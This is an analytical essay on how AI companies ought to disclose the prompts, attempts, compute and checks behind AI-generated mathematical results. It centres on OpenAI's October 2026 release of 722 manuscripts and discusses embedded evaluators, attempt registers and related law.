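AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. The group objects to such testing because it risks creating a two-tier system in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The rest of the document is advice for companies that continue the testing anyway.

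Progress would also be much easier to measure if companies complied. Anyone could give the public model the same prompt and see how often it succeeded, so outsiders would depend far less on the company's records. But developers have good reason to test unreleased models on hard problems, because the tests show them what the models can do before the public gets them.

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused it of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's position. The accusation is fair, since OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on AGMAI's recommendations for how to release the results, while the results came from an internal model. OpenAI had already produced many of them, though, when AGMAI made the request.

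AGMAI's remaining advice is much more specific than the declaration's:

| Item | Leiden Declaration | AGMAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Disclose the tools used | Name the model |
| Prompts and reasoning | No specific request | Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning |
| Computing | Disclose the resources used | Give the time taken and estimated cost of each result |
| Failures | No request | For a large batch, say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve and how people chose the problems |
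| Earlier work | Find and credit sources, or admit that this wasn't possible | Search the literature, and cite earlier papers even if the model found the idea independently |
| Checking | People take responsibility, with formal proofs where feasible | Formalize proofs as far as possible, and state what remains unformalized |
| Publication | Use peer-reviewed outlets | Publish promptly, in a repository that no AI company controls |

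The medallists' letter overlaps with both on credit for earlier work. AGMAI asks more of companies on failures than mathematicians ask of each other. It also calls for companies to help pay people to work on understanding proofs that nobody yet understands, with existing non-profits deciding who gets the money.

The group received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and says a clear plurality supported its recommendations. A plurality may be less than half, and people with strong views were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is only rough evidence of what mathematicians want.

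### Why ask more of an AI than of a mathematician?

*A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), published the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, argues that mathematicians should borrow a rule from experimental science. Physicists have to describe their apparatus as well as their results, and anyone who proves a theorem with AI agents should likewise explain in detail how they used the agents, so that others can learn the method and settle disputes about priority.

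Some of his readers objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document the moment they had an idea, and that a proof a computer can check is already easier to reproduce than most research. One reader asked why we should demand more of a language model than of a person.

This is a good objection if the only claim is that the theorem is true. But a company usually also claims that its model found the proof, with little help and at a certain cost, and the proof isn't evidence for any of that. These are claims about how a machine performs, often one the company hopes to sell, so it's reasonable to ask for the kind of evidence we would want about any other machine.

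### A disclosure record

A disclosure record is the information a company publishes along with a claim. The one below combines AGMAI's list with the problems that came up in earlier cases. Each field lets a reader detect a particular error:

| Field | What the company should state | Error a reader can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, date of the version, and whether outsiders can use it | Crediting a product with what a stronger internal model did |
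| Prompts | Everything people typed, with dates | A hint that pointed the model towards the answer |
| Problems and runs | How many of each, who chose the problems, and when runs stopped | Taking a rare success for a reliable ability |
| Compute | The amount for each result, and the total including failures | A low price that leaves out the failures |
| Human help | Who steered the work, selected outputs or edited them | Crediting the model with a person's idea |
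| Sources used | Papers, files and websites the model could read, and relevant training data | Presenting a known or borrowed idea as new |
| Checks made | Who checked what, by which method, and who paid them | Taking a check of one thing for a check of another |
| Known faults | Gaps, failed checks and dated corrections | Building on a step that the company already doubts |

AGMAI asks for the number of unsolved problems but not the number of runs on each one, and a reader needs both. Suppose a company runs its model 50 times on each of 100 problems and solves ten of them, and that the model has a 5% chance of solving each of those ten in a single run. A customer who runs the model once on each of the 100 problems should expect to solve 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 of them. The company could truthfully report that its model solved ten out of 100, which is 20 times what the customer should expect.

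A company should disclose which version of the model it used, because companies sometimes test a model while still training it, as OpenAI did with the first batch of First Proof.

All the proposals above come from mathematicians, but the record also works for laboratory science if it includes the number of hypotheses tested as well as the number of runs. For the chemists' failing catalyst, the record would show that people had to test four of the model's explanations to find the right one, because the model hadn't identified it itself.

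The record covers only what happened in the project, so a company that claims its AI sped up the work should add a line on how it estimated the time the work would have taken without the AI.

### The record for OpenAI's October release

For the 722 manuscripts, the completed record would look like this:

| Field | What OpenAI gave | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | An "internal frontier model", linked to the Navier–Stokes result | Its name, and which version produced which result |
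| Prompts | A description of the usual procedure | The prompts used for the results |
| Problems and runs | About 4,000 problems | The list of failures, and how people chose the problems |
| Compute | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result | Compute for each problem, and the total |
| Human help | Most results came from one prompt to one agent, with some exceptions named | Who selected the results, and by what standard |
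| Sources used | Citations in the manuscripts, and a procedure for correcting them | What relevant material was in the training data |
| Checks made | Lean versions of many proofs | A check of whether each written proof matches its Lean version |
| Known faults | A warning about unformalized results, and a public history of corrections | An assessment of each unformalized proof |

OpenAI's disclosures were strongest on known faults. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI promised to record each correction as a new version and keep the old one public, so readers can see what changed after the first withdrawals. Many journals don't handle corrections this well. OpenAI also named exceptions to its usual procedure, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose text a person had edited for readability.

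The missing prompts are harder to excuse. International Business Times, citing Scientific American, reports that OpenAI did not publish them, although at least one line has become public. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi) quotes an instruction telling the model that even if a problem is "open", it should "resolve it and present a full solution". This contains no mathematical idea, but it may well have stopped the model from giving up when it recognised a famous problem. OpenAI stressed that most results took only one prompt, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Readers need to see the prompts to judge how much that means, because a single prompt could be one sentence stating a conjecture or two pages suggesting how to attack it.

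Readers also can't tell from the average how much compute each family of results took. If the average covers all 372 families, they took 372 × 3 = 1,116 hours in total. That could mean about three hours for each family, or one hour each for 360 of them and 63 hours each for the other twelve. The twelve could easily include the most important results, and anyone who used the average to estimate the compute needed for a major theorem would then be too low by a factor of about 20.

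AGMAI had asked for a summary of the reasoning behind every result, but OpenAI supplied summaries for only ten families, or under 3%. The summaries may also be of limited use. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says he found the reasoning document for another OpenAI result "interesting but opaque", although it addressed a question he had left open in 2016 and he was as well placed as anyone to follow it. A reasoning summary is most useful for working out when an idea arose or whether it was borrowed. Readers who want to understand the mathematics will usually need a better paper.

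The field for sources would have helped in the dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's data. Smithsonian magazine quoted OpenAI's first answer, that it could not rule out an influence on its models. That answer would be a good entry in a disclosure record, and a better one would add what the company had and hadn't searched.

AGMAI had also asked for computer-readable labels linking each written proof to its Lean version. OpenAI left these out, according to the Arabic-language news site Elbadil, so readers can't easily look for mismatches like those in the Navier–Stokes paper. AGMAI did not grade the release and left that to mathematicians in general. In a statement quoted in ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, it called the release the start of the process of people coming to understand the work.

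### Should anyone hold a proof back?

The record is of little use if the company keeps the result secret. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, announced that the company's model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but OpenAI did not publish the solutions until 6 October. For those 15 days, a mathematician working on an open problem had reason to fear that OpenAI had already solved it, but had no way to find out.

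Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three ways OpenAI handled the release of its results on 26 October. It simply published its new mathematics. It published the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis and asked a group of experts to write explanations. It left the release of the Yang–Mills material to David Gross's committee, which at first kept all of it private. AGMAI called for that material to be released immediately, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

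The committee said it wanted to be "convinced that it is correct" before publishing, Hindustan Times reported. The committee released the Lean code on 10 November but withheld the 1,147-page written proof. On 25 November it released the rest, including the material on other theories, and marked each item as unassessed. OpenAI says the written proof of the Yang–Mills result had existed since 9 September, so the public received it 77 days later, which was 30 days after the announcement.

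In their statement that day, Douglas and colleagues still defended the idea of a hold. Their review had found that the original formal theorem was too weak and that earlier work lacked proper credit. They argued that a short, fixed delay lets readers receive a proof together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They pointed out that arXiv, the main server for preprints in physics and mathematics, also holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them. But they accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and suggested that physicists discuss it under a professional society. They said they would not delay any more releases until then.

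Peter Woit objects that OpenAI had already announced what it had proved while the proof was still secret. Newspapers could repeat the claim before specialists could challenge it. Woit could guess that the claim about the Standard Model was misleading, for example, but he couldn't confirm that the theory lacked a Higgs field until he saw the material. The comparison with arXiv fails because arXiv doesn't publicise a paper's conclusions while its moderators are still looking at the paper.

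Withholding the written proof after the code was released made even less sense. Woit (2026) reports in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours other people were using AI agents to turn the code into readable documents, which they published.

The committee is right that checking a proof before release is valuable, but as Woit argues, a company shouldn't issue a press release about a proof it keeps secret. A company can satisfy both by keeping the claim and the proof private during the check and publishing them on the same day. The check needs a fixed time limit because other people may be working on the same problem in the meantime. The limit could be perhaps two weeks for an ordinary result and a month or so for a thousand-page one. If the claim leaks, the company should publish the proof at once and mark it as unchecked. A company worried about losing priority can publish a hash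 of the manuscript when the check begins.

### What disclosure would cost

Companies have some legitimate reasons not to publish a complete record, but most of these reasons apply to only a few fields.

The most obvious concern about disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. A rival could train its own model on the full text of another model's reasoning, or copy the software that coordinates a large group of agents. It would learn much less from a model's name, a count of failed problems or a list of known errors. Compute figures might reveal how efficient a model is, but OpenAI has volunteered them when they made a result look efficient, so it presumably doesn't consider them very secret. A company that considers its prompt too valuable to publish is more or less admitting that the prompt contributed to the result.

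A company might also fear that a rival will use its record to overtake it. A list of unsolved problems shows where a model is weak, and a half-finished approach may be all another team needs to solve the problem. Academics have the same fear about AI companies. Woit (2026) writes in *Getting Access* that a recent physics workshop held some panels for academics only, because participants thought people connected to AI companies might take their ideas and exploit them with better models. A company could protect unfinished work by publishing the record only when a project ends, and it could delay its list of failures by six months without making the list much less informative.

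In biology, disclosure can be dangerous. If a model found a way to make a virus spread more easily, the prompts and genetic sequences could help someone repeat the work, and even the failed attempts would save them time. The company should then publish only the model's name, the number of attempts, the type of check and the general subject. A company could misuse this exception by calling any embarrassing detail hazardous, so an outsider should confirm that the danger is real.

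Finally, the record can be short. Mathematicians already can't keep up with 722 manuscripts, and more disclosure could add to the backlog if OpenAI published thousands of transcripts as well. For the October release, most of the record would fit in a spreadsheet with about 4,000 rows, one for each problem, and columns for the field of mathematics, the number of runs, the compute used and the outcome. That would take far less time to read than a single long proof.

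For almost every result, a company could sensibly publish in full the model and version, the problems and runs, the compute, the checks made and the known faults. It should normally publish the prompts, human help and sources too, and show a trusted reviewer any parts it has good reason to keep private. Those private parts would include complete reasoning and agent logs, the software around the model, searches of the training data, other people's unpublished drafts, and anything hazardous.

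The public record should name any material that only the reviewer has seen. For Navier–Stokes, the entry could read, "A reviewer searched the training data up to 8 September and found none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts." Readers would learn a good deal from that without seeing any of the data. If the entry were just marked "confidential", they couldn't tell whether anyone had looked.

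## Who could check the disclosures, and why would companies comply?

Independent testers, evaluators inside the companies and other scientists could each check part of a disclosure record, but nobody yet does so routinely for scientific results. The outsiders with the best access to AI companies study safety rather than scientific results, and the main AI laws in California, New York and the EU also focus on other matters. A company would therefore open its records mainly because customers, investors or rivals gave it a reason to.

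### Why a record needs a checker

Readers can check some fields of the record themselves, by running a Lean proof or looking up a cited paper. They can't check the number of attempts or a claim that one prompt was enough, because failed runs and extra prompts leave no trace outside the company. If OpenAI had tried 8,000 problems in October and reported only 4,000, the 722 manuscripts would look the same.

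An auditor with access to the logs could check both claims. She could test whether most results took one prompt by picking 50 of the 372 families at random and reading everything staff typed for each. If people had given undisclosed help with 10% of the families, the chance of her sample including none of them would be about 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

Sampling published results can't reveal missing failures, so to find those she would compare the list of problems with the computers' usage records. At three hours each, 4,000 problems should take 12,000 hours. If the computers had spent 30,000 hours on mathematics, the company would have to explain the other 18,000. The failures might have run longer than average, or the company might have left some problems off the list.

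The possible checkers hold different things, so they can confirm different claims:

| Checker | What the checker holds | What it can confirm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test-holder | Problems and answers the company hasn't seen | How often a model succeeds | The company pays for the test or sees it early |
| Embedded evaluator | Access to internal models, logs and staff | Attempts, prompts and human help | The company limits access or redacts the evidence |
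| Register | A dated list of planned attempts | Whether the company reported every registered attempt | The company tries the problems privately first |
| Outside scientists | Use of the model | Whether the model can repeat a result | The company picks friendly scientists or changes the model |
| Community repository | Proofs, reviews and corrections | Who has checked what | Nobody has time to do the reviewing |

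### The test-holder that OpenAI paid

Epoch AI's FrontierMath shows how a conflict of interest can damage trust even if nobody cheats. When Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this.

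Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership with OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and its promise not to train on them was only verbal. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

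In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. The released model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may also have used more computing, better software around the model and a different selection of problems in its own test. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, but customers who had heard about the 25% could easily have expected more than they got.

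Epoch now holds back some of the solutions, and GPT-5 Pro's results on those problems gave no sign of memorised answers. But a company can see the questions whenever a model on its servers answers them, so a secret test is fully secret only the first time it is run. The company also decides whether Epoch can test an unreleased model. A test-holder could reduce the conflict of interest by taking money from several companies through a common fund, and by showing contributors the contract before they write any problems.

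A test-holder measures capability. It can't find out how a company obtained a particular proof last month, which requires access to the company's records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, set out its conditions. The forum wants evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). It also wants them to be able to reach the board and publish their results without fear of retaliation.

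Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic gave METR a lot of freedom. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs the company's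 approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some relevant information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so evaluators see it and give the public their evidence and conclusions instead. The same reasoning applies to the parts of a scientific disclosure record that a company can't publish.

Under an earlier agreement with Anthropic, METR had already been checking the company's claim about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Its researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They thought AI's help was a large part of the reason. The plausible range was wide, about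 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Counting unreleased models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an outsider who looked only at public models would have seen less acceleration.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up the pace significantly but had not doubled it. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under a factor of two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The public statement was more confident than the analysis behind it, and readers of the public report could not have known this.

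However, readers can't fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so and to say which conclusions depended on that evidence, which is much better than an undisclosed omission.

There are good reasons to trust METR. It is funded by donations, takes no payment for evaluations, and has published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's reports on automated research didn't adequately support its own conclusion. But METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, and it can't do this work unless a company gives it access.

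OpenAI's first arrangements are more restrictive. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's unpaid six-week pilot begins in December, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

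Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right given Transluce's own description.

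The terms would make it hard to check a scientific claim. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it confirmed how many problems OpenAI's unreleased model had tried in October, it could tell only OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but a rumour or hint that staff discussed over lunch may not appear in any log. At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, so it would have difficulty finding out whether Mestre's thesis drafts had reached Claude.

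The volume of material is another problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but the researchers reported this limitation themselves. Checking a sample of 50 results would be much less work than reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents, though the evaluators would need a mathematician or biologist to recognise a useful hint.

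### Registering attempts in advance

Medical research has long had a similar problem with unreported failures. A drug company could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing.

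Registration probably reduced the share of trials reporting a benefit. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large, publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Other things also changed, including the treatments, but researchers who had named their main outcome in advance could no longer switch to a more favorable one unnoticed.

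Many clinical trials have not reported their results as the law requires. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, only 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all. A register works much better if someone punishes those who ignore it, but the regulator hadn't imposed any fines, even though the law allows more than $10,000 a day.

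A register for AI attempts on open problems could work like this:

1. Before starting, the company deposits its list of problems, the model version, the budget for each problem, and a definition of success. The register dates the entry and keeps it private.
2. The company runs the model and reports an outcome for every problem by a fixed deadline.
3. The register publishes the entry when the company announces a result or when the deadline passes, whichever comes first. Any problem without a reported outcome counts as a failure.

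If OpenAI had registered its 4,000 problems, mathematicians would now have the list of failures that Andrew Sutherland wanted. They would also know how OpenAI had defined a solution before seeing the results.

The main weakness is that a company can try the problems privately before it registers them. Suppose it tries 1,000 problems, solves 50, and then registers those 50 along with ten it failed to solve. It can then report solving 50 out of 60, a success rate of 83%, when its actual rate was 5%. This is harder to do with a drug trial, because patients, doctors and ethics committees all know about the trial, whereas an AI company can run a model without telling anyone.

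An outsider could prevent this by choosing the problems and handing them over only when the time limit starts, as First Proof's organisers did. If a company wants to use its own list of problems, an embedded evaluator could check the earlier logs for private attempts. A company would need to register only the runs from which it planned to quote a success rate, so it could still explore freely with a model.

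### Letting other scientists rerun results

Outside scientists could also check a claim by repeating the original runs on the same model, with and without the hints. The model could stay on the company's servers.

This works only if the company keeps the original version of the model available, since a later version may have been trained on the published solution. A scientist also needs assurance that the company won't cut off her access if she reports unfavourable findings. She may need the same model for her own research, which gives her a reason to soften her criticism.

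Who gets access to the models matters for science as well as for checking companies' claims. According to an unconfirmed account, an invitation-only physics workshop led to the formation of a small group of US theorists who are seeking preferred access to models and computing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group reportedly hopes to eventually create something open to many more people. Until then, its members could use the best models on problems while their competitors work on the same problems without them. They would also be among the few people able to check the companies' claims, but would have little reason to annoy the companies that give them access.

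The Leiden Declaration had fairer access as one of its main aims, and Scientific American describes it as an attempt to level the playing field between universities and companies. To have its disclosures checked, a company could let an independent body choose scientists at random from qualified applicants, with a contract that protects their access whatever they find. It could also limit these accounts to reruns, so that the checkers don't gain a research advantage.

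### Repositories and the Harvard summit

Somebody also has to track which results people have checked. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to discuss how their field should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends connected, curated repositories of mathematics, reusable libraries of formal proofs maintained with the help of specialists, and lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies.

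A repository that companies don't control could attach reviews and corrections to each AI proof. A reader could then see, for example, that three specialists had read the main argument but nobody had compared it with the Lean code. Because the repository would record only public checks, verifying a company's account of what happened before publication would require evaluators or a register.

It would also need reviewers, and mathematicians get little credit for that kind of work. The summit recommended that hiring and promotion committees reward people who turn a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics. It also recommended that they value a person's independent proof or partial progress even if an AI has produced overlapping work. This might help a doctoral student whose thesis problem is solved in a company's October release.

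The report also argues that mathematicians should stop placing the greatest value on proving something first, especially when AI tools could find the proof with little effort. If they did, companies might have less reason to announce a result before anyone has checked it. But hiring committees have no power over OpenAI, and newspapers and investors will probably still care who was first, so the change would protect young mathematicians more than it would restrain companies.

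### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they release them, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law partly covers unreleased models, because developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

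These rules could cover a model's ability to help design a dangerous virus, but they wouldn't cover a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company wouldn't break that rule by lying about how many theorems its model had failed to prove.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents but doesn't require companies to substantiate scientific claims. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, also over safety, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

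The EU's AI Act comes a little closer to requiring these disclosures. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, including whether they used data from people's interactions with their products. This is relevant to Buckmaster's question to OpenAI, although he can't find out from a summary whether the company used his own drafts. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. But these duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so they probably don't cover a model that it uses only to prove theorems in-house. None of these laws requires a company to disclose its attempt count, its prompts or the people who helped.

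More general laws do apply to scientific claims. In the United States, companies may not mislead consumers in advertising, or investors about anything that matters to the share price. As both Anthropic and OpenAI approach stock listings, a false success rate in a document for investors could lead to an expensive lawsuit. A vague boast that a model is a brilliant scientist probably wouldn't, so companies have a reason to be careful with numbers but also to avoid publishing any.

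### What others could withhold from an unverified claim

Journals made clinical trial registration normal by refusing to publish unregistered trials, but they have less power over AI companies. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts without waiting for a journal to accept any of them. Journals could still require a disclosure record for papers that academics write with a company, because academics need publications for their careers.

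Prizes are also a weak incentive. OpenAI, for example, doesn't intend to claim the one for Navier–Stokes. Public funders have more influence. They could require a company to let outsiders rerun results before its model becomes part of a publicly funded research programme. They could also ignore unverified discoveries when deciding what to buy.

Customers probably have the most leverage. If OpenAI asks a drug company for a share of future discoveries, the drug company can first test the model on 30 of its own unpublished problems. It can also write the right to inspect logs into the contract. The customer would learn more this way than from any press release, but other people would learn nothing if the contract kept the results secret.

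In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how competition can push sellers to disclose what they know about quality. Suppose that companies' success rates on some test are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that customers can verify any rate a company reveals. If nobody reveals a rate, customers assume that each company is average, at 50%. A company at 90% then has a reason to reveal its rate. Once the companies above 50% have done so, customers assume that the silent ones average 25%, so those above 25% reveal theirs too. In theory this continues until every company except the worst has a reason to reveal its rate.

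Disclosure costs something in practice, which stops the process early. Suppose that the trouble of disclosing is as bad for a company as losing 15 percentage points of reputation. If every company below some rate *t* stays silent, customers assume the silent ones average *t*/2. A company exactly at *t* doesn't mind either way when

t − 15 = t/2,

which gives *t* = 30. Companies below 30% therefore stay silent. If the cost were 40 points, *t* would be 80, and most companies would disclose nothing. Cheaper checks therefore lead to more disclosure.

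The argument also fails if customers can't verify the rates, because a company at 20% can then claim 90% as easily as anyone else. In September, for example, Altman immediately matched Amodei's promise of access, presumably because refusing would have looked bad, but OpenAI's terms in November gave its evaluators much less access than Anthropic had given METR. People could see the difference only because the evaluators had the right to publish the terms.

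### The case against mandatory disclosure

Governments could require companies to disclose, but there are serious arguments against it. The most important is that an honest account of how AI speeds up research may help others speed up too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report on these grounds. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he feared "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Someone who worries about runaway AI progress should take this argument seriously, even though it is also convenient for Anthropic. But the argument is much stronger for hiding training methods than for hiding the number of attempts.

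A mandatory rule could also lead companies to publish less. A cautious company may keep a theorem secret if announcing it brings legal duties, and mathematicians would be worse off with no proof than with a badly documented one. The law would also have to define a scientific claim. A broad definition could cover a graduate student who used a chatbot for one lemma, while a narrow one could let a company avoid the rule by calling its press release a demonstration.

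A false scientific claim also often does less harm than a false safety claim. If OpenAI exaggerates how independently its model proved a theorem, it may mislead investors and deprive some mathematicians of credit, but the theorem is still true. People correct many such claims quickly without any law, as Bloom did with the ten Erdős problems.

These are strong objections to a law that forces every company to publish a full record for every result. They are weaker objections to a narrow rule that applies only when a large developer uses a success rate, a cost or a claim of autonomy to sell a product or raise money. The company would have to keep the records behind that claim and show them to an independent examiner on request. It could still publish any theorem without a record, provided it made no such claims about how the model found it.
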